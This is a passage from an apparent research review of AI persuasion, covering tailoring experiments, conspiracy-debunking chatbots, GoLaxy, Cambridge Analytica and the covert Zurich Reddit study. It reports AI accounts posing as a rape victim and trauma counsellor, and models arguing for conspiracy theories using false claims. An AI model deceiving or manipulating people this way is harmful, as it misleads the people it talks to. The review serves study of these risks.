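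The wrongly tailored posts matter because real persuaders have to guess what their audience is like. In the invented camera scheme example, a correct match gained 1 point over the best untailored message and a mismatch lost 3, so a campaign would have to guess right more than three times out of four for tailoring to do better on average. The model that read people's ChatGPT histories failed to recognise half of the women as women.

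### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

The largest effect comes from the smallest experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei et al., November 2026). Twenty-four people argued with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In two of each person's four conversations, GPT-4 Turbo received these measurements with every reply and used them to choose its tone. Participants didn't know about this until halfway through the session.

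While the sensing was hidden, people rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Over the whole session, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when the chatbot was adaptive (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). This is equivalent to about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, more than twenty times the difference Hackenburg and colleagues found. Opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

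However, the adaptive chatbot received not only data but also instructions to infer the person's state and adapt, which the ordinary chatbot did not have. The two chatbots also differed in style. About 68% of the adaptive chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the ordinary chatbot's, and the adaptive chatbot's conversations were slightly shorter. People might have been more impressed by a chatbot that made statements than by one that kept asking rhetorical questions.

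In an earlier check, judges compared replies that GPT-4 Turbo wrote with and without the heartbeat data and the instruction. They noticed emotional adaptation in nearly all cases when the model had both, in 15% when it had only the instruction and in 3% when it had only the data. So the data changed the replies, but this doesn't establish that the model inferred anyone's feelings correctly. Giving it the same instruction with another person's heartbeat data would show whether the tailoring was accurate or only changed the style, much as the wrongly tailored donation appeals do.

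### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | What the persuader knew | Difference from the untailored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Attitude and stated reasons, sometimes also personal details | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* | 3,681 | Traits and beliefs | No clear difference |
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | Psychological profile | Significantly more influence |
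| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | 1,300 | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | None in one study, 2.6% of a ten-cent bonus in the other |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six personal details | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
| *Sensed but Not Told* | 24 | Heart rate and pupil size | About 9.5 points out of 100 |

Poor information may not fully explain why tailoring fails. A person's age and job reveal little about why they oppose a policy, but the persuaders in the UK experiment had people's own explanations and still gained less than a point from tailoring. It would be odd if GPT-4 could do much more with six details from a form. If it did, one possible reason is that Salvi and colleagues limited it to one or two sentences in each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than it does for a chatbot that can try several. However, when they analysed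 the wording of the debates, GPT-4's language looked much the same with and without the personal details.

The results also depend on how persuasive the untailored message is. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reanalyses data from a study of ads that matched people's personalities. Some ads were much more persuasive than others, whoever saw them, and matching made only a tiny difference by comparison. Researchers who compare a tailored average ad with an untailored one may find a real gain, but a campaign could easily have gained more by choosing a better ad for everyone. Campaigns would have to find that ad by testing, since, as Stafford notes, professionals are no better than the public at predicting which messages will work.

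Some of the disagreement also depends on what the researchers measured, because ratings can make tailoring look more or less effective than it is. On a common 100-point scale, hidden sensing raised the chatbot's persuasiveness rating by about 24 points, but the shift in opinion over the session was less than half as large. One participant thought the chatbot's points were valid but didn't change their opinion. In the second donation study, by contrast, readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, even though tailored posts as a whole raised more money.

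Sample size may explain more than any of these. With 24 participants, the headset study needed an opinion shift of about half a point on the seven-point scale, or 8 points out of 100, for the result to be statistically significant. In the debates, information had to raise GPT-4's odds by about 53% to reach significance. If the true effect is half a point out of 100, small studies will usually find nothing, and the few that do find something will greatly exaggerate it. Journals and newspapers are then more likely to notice the exaggerated results. This problem affects the estimate from 76,977 people much less, so that estimate deserves the most weight for conversations about politics.

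### What 0.43 points could mean in an election

To turn an average shift of 0.43 points into votes, one has to make assumptions about how opinions are spread and who takes part.

Suppose a country with 10 million eligible voters holds a referendum. Their support for the proposal is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 would vote yes. If a campaign's chatbot talked to everyone and raised each person's support by 0.43 points, the 0.43% of voters just below 50, or 43,000 people, would switch to yes. In practice, few voters would spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot, so assume 5% do. In the UK experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so assume 40% lasts until polling day. Assume also that 65% of eligible voters vote.

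| Assumption added at each step | Yes supporters gained from tailoring | Yes supporters gained from the untailored conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to the chatbot | 43,000 | 850,000 |
| Only 5% do | 2,150 | 42,500 |
| 40% of the effect lasts | 860 | 17,000 |
| 65% of people vote | 559 | 11,050 |

Tailoring would win about 560 votes in this example, or between 290 and 830 given the confidence interval. If opinion is polarised, so that half as many people as assumed are close to 50, these numbers halve. The calculation also assumes that the gain from tailoring fades at the same rate as the rest of the effect.

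The 560 extra votes from tailoring could decide a very close referendum, but the campaign could gain as many by having about 25,000 more untailored conversations, on top of the 500,000 it already needs. Tailoring is the better investment only if collecting everyone's reasons costs less than 5% of the campaign's budget for conversations.

### What remains untested

The UK experiment used models available by May 2025, and a more capable model might make better use of the same explanation. These experiments also don't show what a chatbot could do with months of someone's conversations instead of a paragraph written for a survey. Tailoring a written message to a person's stated reasons also needs a large test, because a leaflet or email gives no chance to ask for those reasons.

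The biggest gap is that none of the experiments gave the persuader a verified history of how people came to hold their beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to explain their opinions, but not how they had formed them, and could not have checked anything people said about their past. We therefore do not know whether a campaign would persuade Anna more easily if it knew that a friend had taught her to distrust the police, or Ruth if it knew about the flood.

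To test whether drawing on a person's history makes a message more persuasive, researchers would need people whose histories they could confirm, perhaps from repeated interviews over several years. They could randomly assign each person a message that draws on their own history, a message that draws only on their current reasons, or the best untailored message. A further group could receive a message built on someone else's history, to test whether any personal story is persuasive.

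The necessary sample size depends on how much difference the history makes. With the 15-point standard deviation from the camera example, a study would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, and about 19,000 in each group to detect a difference of 0.43 points. Researchers are unlikely to verify that many life stories, so an early study could probably detect only an effect several times larger than the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured for stated reasons.

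## Experiments on conversations that answer a person's own reasons

A chatbot doesn't need advance information about someone who types out his own objections to, say, police cameras. That may be why such information added only 0.43 points in the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. If so, answering a person's reasons could still account for much of a conversation's persuasive effect.

The chatbots might instead have used general arguments that would have worked equally well on anyone. To find out, researchers would have to vary only whether the replies address the person's own reasons.

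### Answering the evidence for a conspiracy theory

In the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) first asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the person's explanation and rating, and told it to argue against the theory by responding to that person's evidence. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. The chats had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

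In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). About 27% of the treatment group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The difference in the second experiment was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, belief had not changed significantly since the end of the chat. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

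These figures come from the original article, which contained errors. *Science*, which published it, issued an expression of concern in June 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. The main finding still seems to hold. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the average reduction is still about 20% of the initial belief and lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

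However, the experiments don't show how much the tailoring contributed. Everyone in the treatment group got replies to their own evidence, and no group read an equally good general case against the theory.

### Facts, rapport and tailoring

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why these conversations work by changing one feature at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

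| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The model keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the chat as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model uses no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly less effective than the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so the other features may have smaller effects.

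Rapport seems to have contributed little. The model that only informed people did much less to validate their feelings or look for common ground, yet it reduced belief just as much. The model without evidence was as warm as the standard one, told more stories and appealed to empathy more often. For example, it asked people who thought 9/11 was an inside job to consider the victims and rescuers. Facts also mattered outside conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which AI canvassers in the Canadian and Polish elections became much less persuasive when they could not make factual claims.

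People might also have changed their minds because they defer to machines, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation. In a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as those who knew it was an AI. People with low trust in AI also changed their beliefs substantially, though less than people with high trust. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that surveys before and after a chat can't rule out deference, because they don't measure what people think the chatbot is. In transcripts from the 2024 study, they found that the people most invested in a theory often resisted, and that some dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of official sources.

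These results don't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the tailoring. The weakest version in the table lacked both, because a model that can't use evidence or counterarguments also can't rebut the evidence a person has given.

In the second experiment, which had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2, some participants received a single message written in response to their evidence, with no chance to reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 in a control group. After adjusting for initial belief, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%), so the conversation was about 27% more persuasive. In the UK experiment, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The gap may be smaller here because the message already answered the person's reasons, but the two studies also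 differed in subject, length and model, and the 79% estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

A better test would use single messages, so that participants could not supply the missing reasons during a chat. Participants would first explain why they believed a theory. The researchers would then randomly assign each person a message that answers their own evidence, one that answers another believer's evidence for the same theory, or the best general case against it. All the messages would have the same length and number of factual claims. Groups of about 350, the size Costello and colleagues used, would probably be enough to detect a difference of 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues also suggest varying personalisation separately from the amount and selection of evidence.

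### Arguing for false beliefs

If evidence is what persuades people, true beliefs should have an advantage, since there is more good evidence for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to lie except where noted in the table.

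| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with an instruction to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, then, the truth had no consistent advantage unless the researchers told the model to stick to the truth. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theory as slightly stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). But arguments against a theory produced very large changes more often, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favor.

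The instruction to be truthful reduced the share of false claims in arguments for a theory from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't, and belief fell. Even when it did, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard model. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, so an honest persuader would lose little by using the instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. When the researchers asked it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

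Even the truthful model raised belief somewhat, apparently by selecting true statements and leaving out their context. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points.

Participants who had heard arguments for a theory then had a second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. But it came immediately and covered everything the first model had got wrong, whereas the target of a real campaign might never receive a correction. All the participants were also initially undecided, so the results don't show whether AI can convince someone who firmly rejects a theory.

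### AI against canvassers and champion debaters

People can also answer someone's reasons, so comparing AI with human persuaders helps show what AI adds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

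| Persuader | Preparation | Shift on a 0–100 scale, against control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
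| AI | An instruction to use information | About 12.9 |

The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues. Coaching let the debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it made no statistically clear difference to how persuasive they were.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

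This suggests another explanation for the small benefit of knowing a person's reasons in advance. A chatbot that makes 37 claims may include the one that matters to Tom without knowing which it is. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, but their data can't distinguish it from two others: that each claim adds a little persuasion, or that people take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the chatbot succeeds by covering many arguments, knowing Tom's reasons should help more when it can only make a few. In *Just the Facts*, however, shorter replies with a third fewer claims were no less effective against conspiracy theories. Perhaps a few well-chosen facts are enough when someone has already said exactly what convinced them.

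The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

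Canvassers normally work face to face, where their manner may matter more, and all the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

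### Differences between models and a comparison with campaign ads

Campaigns reach many voters through advertising, which can't answer anyone's objections. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in total for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. One of them compared AI conversations with real campaign ads. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, chatbots increased the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and a video ad by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots gained 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad the researchers had tested in an earlier study. The ads lasted no more than a minute, so the chatbots also had more time to make their case.

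In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model, with an average gain of 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). An instruction to rely on information raised Claude's gain from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive, even though removing facts altogether makes it much less persuasive.

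Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Suggesting concrete actions, such as signing a petition, was associated with the largest shifts in opinion, and challenging the person's position with smaller ones. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with the size of the shift. But the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random. Someone who keeps objecting will receive more rebuttals, and would probably have been harder to persuade anyway.

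### What the role of facts means for psychological exploitation

So far, these experiments give little support to the worry that AI will find each person's psychological weak points and use them, as the campaigner did by sending Ruth a photograph on the anniversary of her flood. Stories and appeals to empathy reduced conspiracy beliefs much less than evidence did. In the policy debates, human persuaders who relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on information.

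But none of the researchers told a chatbot to find and exploit a person's weak point. A model that offers general sympathy because it can't use facts is very different from one that has been given information about Ruth's flood. The experiments show that AI can change people's minds without exploiting a weakness, but they don't show that exploiting one would fail.

A fact-heavy reply can also manipulate. In the policy conversations, the total number of claims a group of persuaders made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. The AI made about 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one roughly every 23 seconds, so nobody could have checked them all. The problem is more serious because some models become less accurate when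 researchers tell them to use more facts.

Knowing a person's reasons can make selective facts more misleading. If Ruth tells a chatbot that she worries about the flood gates, it can repeat the true but misleading figure from the leaflet about the four repaired gates, and this time the figure will seem to address her own concern. The chatbot would be exploiting her willingness to take relevant evidence seriously, not a psychological weakness. She can't inspect what the chatbot leaves out, even if she reasons carefully.

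## Documented campaigns and evidence from real audiences

Outside an experiment, a campaign has to find its targets, get their attention and compete with others trying to persuade them. Campaigns rarely publish their results, and most of what the public knows about those that used personal profiles comes from leaks and sales material. Companies that sell persuasion have a strong incentive to exaggerate, so a campaign's claims need to be distinguished from what it built, what it used on real people, and what effect anyone measured.

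### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, sells software for tracking public opinion. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist now at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of what looked like GoLaxy's internal files. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein first read them by pasting passages into a language model, then brought in Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist who was initially very sceptical. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the source seems to have been an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions.

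That August, Axios said in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that it couldn't verify the files, which were not yet public. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson have since opened the archive to anyone who wants to check their interpretation.

GoLaxy's staff say their Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, can already follow political events, target people in real time and write good content. According to the documents, the system draws on tens of millions of posts and user records from the Chinese platform Weibo, 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. The company uses this data to build profiles of individuals. In an essay reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), Goldstein and Benson write that the profiles cover a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies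 and vulnerabilities, and that AI personas can use them to hold conversations that adapt to the person.

A system that did all this would combine every step of targeted persuasion, from working out why Anna opposes the cameras to arguing with her about it. But the two researchers found no example of such a conversation in the documents, and Goldstein told The Record that the personas are "in theory, tailored to the individual". The published accounts also report no test of whether the profiles were accurate. Language models predicted people's votes poorly even from years of private chats, so there is little reason to assume that profiles built from public posts captured people's reasons.

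The files on American politicians are the best-known part of the leak. GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of at least 117 current and former members of Congress. All those named in the leaked pages are Republicans, but according to The New York Times, the company probably collected data on Democrats too. GoLaxy also tracked more than 2,000 other public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The documents don't show how detailed the politicians' profiles were or what GoLaxy meant to do with them. A profile could be just a list of a politician's positions on Taiwan, which lobbyists also keep.

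The next table sets out the operations that The New York Times and the essay in The Salt Lake Tribune describe.

| Operation | What the documents describe | Evidence of use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2020 | Searching 180,000 Twitter accounts for activists and opinion leaders, then using fake profiles to "correct" critics of the national security law | The company's own account | Not measured |
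| China's Covid lockdowns | Fake Facebook accounts spreading Elon Musk's praise of the government's policy | The company's own account | No apparent difference |
| Taiwan, before the January 2024 election | Profiles of over 5,000 accounts, reports on political debate, and advice on messages and bot networks that would exploit party divisions | Unclear whether GoPro generated or sent any propaganda | Experts disagree |
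| United States | Profiles of politicians and other public figures | US officials saw no operation | Nothing to measure |

The researchers' essay treats Hong Kong and Taiwan as places where GoLaxy has already deployed its technology. Vanderbilt University (2025) was more careful in its own announcement, writing that the company "apparently deployed" campaigns there. The caution seems right, at least for Taiwan, because advising someone to run a bot network doesn't show that GoLaxy ran one.

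Most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, a year after the Taiwanese election and more than four years after the Hong Kong law, yet Axios links personas made with tools including that model to both events. GoLaxy had nothing like a modern chatbot for any work it did in Hong Kong at the time of the law. Modelling what each account's owner believes is also different from finding the influential accounts in a network, which is a much older technique.

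In a statement to The New York Times, GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, said it had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections, and called itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise". It said its products mainly use open data and that it hadn't specially collected data on US officials. After reporters contacted the company, it began removing references to its government work from its website. Former US officials also said that American spy agencies had confirmed its partnerships with Chinese intelligence. This makes the claim of independence hard to believe, although Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. Evidence of government ties does little to show whether the profiling worked.

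*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion for government offices, hospitals and universities. These customers mostly want to hear about online complaints before their superiors do. The industry's comment-posting software still relies on people, and fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing. The fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. The company also had trouble creating convincing personas on Facebook and was short of money.

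Ohlberg does expect generative AI to help such firms, because people who can write well in foreign languages have been scarce. AI can cut writing costs in this way for every campaign, and this requires no information about the reader.

Nobody has measured whether GoLaxy changed anyone's opinion. The company claims only that its system had "already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments", which may mean that officials liked the system. Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing opposes, kept the presidency in 2024 but came out weaker, and voters had many reasons for that unrelated to GoLaxy.

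### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz's campaign and then Donald Trump's in the 2016 US election, also claimed more than the evidence supported. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told audiences that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. In its marketing material, the company claimed to have up to 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans.

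Cambridge Analytica had real data, and it obtained much of it improperly. A psychologist, Aleksandr Kogan, ran a personality quiz on Facebook that around 270,000 people took. Facebook then let such apps collect data about users' friends as well, and it later put the number of people affected at up to 87 million. Kogan used Likes to estimate people's personality scores. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the quiz takers, who were told that the app would not collect identifying information.

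The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the company's computers and reported its conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. It found that most of the methods were standard and used commonly available software, that the claim about data points might have been exaggerated, and that some staff privately doubted the models' accuracy. Kogan has disputed that his scores were accurate enough to target individuals, though he had an obvious interest in playing down what he had built.

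It is less clear how much either campaign relied on the scores. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital advertising, said that he didn't use personality targeting because he didn't think it worked. Neither campaign is known to have compared personality-matched ads with a randomly assigned alternative, so there is no known measurement of their effect. The scandal established that a company could take data on tens of millions of people without their consent, but not that the data had changed anyone's vote. People on both sides of the argument often treat these as one question.

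### The covert experiment on Reddit

For about four months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView and recorded the results. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The people who received these comments did not know that they were part of an experiment or that a machine was answering them.

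In one version, a language model guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and a second model used these guesses to write the reply. A generic version was given only the post, and another used a model trained on past comments that had won deltas.

According to the researchers' draft report, which they decided not to publish after a public outcry, the personalised comments won a delta about 18% of the time, the generic ones about 17%, those from the specially trained model 9%, and those from ordinary users about 3%. The AI did far better than most people on the forum, but guessing the poster's traits added only roughly one percentage point, which is well within the range of chance. This agrees with the large UK experiment, although the generic comments here had the advantage of answering reasons the poster had just given.

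In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) puts the AI accounts at the 98th percentile of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors had rated arguments by GPT-4o, one of the models the accounts used, at about the 78th percentile of people's arguments in the same style. Linch takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests can understate what AI can do when nobody restrains it. The accounts posed, for example, as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. But the two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because contractors' ratings and deltas from posters measure different things.

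The forum is also an unusually easy place to change minds. Its users have asked for counterarguments, read the replies, and are expected to concede good points. Nobody checked whether they still held the new view a month later. The AI's personas were invented, so some of its success may have come from lying about its experiences, which human users could also do but mostly don't.

### Trials of tailored advertising

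Advertising is a better test of whether tailoring works on people who haven't asked for an argument. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the most cited trial. The researchers inferred personality from Facebook Likes and ran ads matched to extraversion or openness in three campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. Matched ads drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

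Those percentages are increases on a very low purchase rate. The first campaign showed beauty ads to about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. If matched ads lead to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones, and each kind reaches half of the audience, matching adds about one purchase for every 20,000 people who see a matched ad instead of a mismatched one. Because the campaign compared matched ads with mismatched ones, some of the difference may come from mismatched ads putting people off.

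Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic problem in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Facebook tries to show each ad to the people in the advertiser's chosen audience who are most likely to respond to it, rather than to a random sample. Suppose a lively party-themed ad gets clicks from women in their twenties, and a quiet one from women in their forties. Facebook will then show the two ads to different women, even if the advertiser chose the same audience for both, so a difference in sales may reflect who saw the ad as much as what was in it.

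Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. Their reply is reasonable, because each ad did better with its own personality type. If the software were just better at finding buyers for the party ad, that ad would have sold more to introverts as well. To explain the results, the software would have to favour the party ad among extraverts and the other ad among introverts. That is possible, because it optimises within each audience separately, but it's a more complicated explanation than a simple bias. Without random assignment, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

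In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had three language models write ads for *Guardian* articles and chose the best ads for one travel article. They ran these on Meta's platforms in the UK, in separate tests on women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults over 55. Each group had five versions: an image with no text, a generic ad and three tailored ads. One tailored ad changed the tone to suit the group, one introduced themes such as nostalgia for older readers, and one emphasised the parts of the article that seemed likely to appeal to the group.

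Overall, none of the three kinds of tailoring raised engagement (likes, comments, shares and other interactions). Changing the tone significantly reduced engagement among older adults. Including text didn't seem to matter much either. Among women, 26% of those who saw the image without text engaged with it, compared with 21% of those who saw the generic ad.

As El Fraihi and colleagues make clear, this was not a randomised experiment, because Meta's software still chose who saw each version. Each version reached about 480 to 820 people, and a test with groups that small can reliably detect a difference only if tailoring raises engagement from about 20% to 26% or more. A relative gain of 5% over the untailored ad, like the one in the UK conversations, would have raised engagement from 20% to 21%, and the trial would almost certainly have missed it. The trial also measured engagement rather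 than change of belief, and the advertisers knew only a person's age or gender. It is good evidence that a demographic label and a chatbot are not enough to transform an ad campaign, but weak evidence about the effect of tailoring to people's reasons.

The researchers also asked 800 people which ad they preferred. Men, women and young adults picked the generic one, although it had done no better on the platform. Older adults thought people like them would prefer the ad in an adapted tone, the version that had done worst with their age group.

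In a further experiment, the team removed all targeting instructions and let Meta's software decide who received the ads. When the ad was a bare image with no text, 63% of the people it reached were men. An ad in a tone meant for women lowered this to 54%. Emphasising parts of the article suited to young adults raised their share of the audience from 41% to 49%. But for two of the three kinds of ad written for people over 55, that group made up only about 8% of the audience, compared with 14% for the bare image. Tailored ads cost less per interaction for most groups, even though they weren't clearly more engaging.

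So a few words in an ad can change its audience by several percentage points. This makes the concern of Eckles and his co-authors more concrete, at least for today's version of the software. It also suggests that tailoring a message can change how many of the people it was written for see it, an effect that persuasion experiments leave out.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Campaigns care more about the cost per vote than about how far opinions move on a scale. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods (cited in Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*).

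Running the AI model accounts for only about 1% of this cost. If the $3.68 per conversation mentioned earlier applies here, persuading one voter takes 13 to 20 conversations. If getting someone into a conversation cost twice as much, the cost per persuaded voter would rise to $95 to $149, and the advantage over traditional methods would mostly disappear. That could easily happen in the last weeks of an election, when campaigns bid against each other for the same voters.

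Tailoring lowers the cost very little. If it makes a conversation 5% more persuasive, the range falls from $48–$75 to about $46–$71, not counting any personal data the campaign buys.

The estimate also applies findings from research participants and ad respondents to voters in general. People who click on an ad to talk to a chatbot about politics are probably more willing to listen than those who don't, and a large campaign would run out of them. The $100 benchmark is also unreliable. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and found that the best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. A cost per vote can't be calculated when the effect is zero, so a single figure can only describe contests where persuasion works, such as ballot measures and primaries.

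### Why strong laboratory effects haven't appeared in public life

By late 2026, AI had beaten champion debaters in experiments, and anyone with a campaign budget could use it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections and in foreign influence operations and found almost none.

Election results after heavy spending on AI-made ads are weaker evidence against AI persuasion than they look. American campaigns had spent $137 million on such ads by October (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*), and Tadepalli gives a later total of at least $187 million. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. The polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of the error that a late swing caused by AI ads should have produced. But AI-made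 ads aren't necessarily tailored to their viewers, and a video generator is a different tool from a chatbot that argues. Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads. And the last polls would already include any voters who had changed their minds by then, so a successful ad campaign needn't cause a polling error.

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate, hold personalised conversations with thousands of voters at once, and record what each voter wants so that later messages can use it. This is the closest any documented campaign has come to collecting people's reasons at scale. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long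 exchanges.

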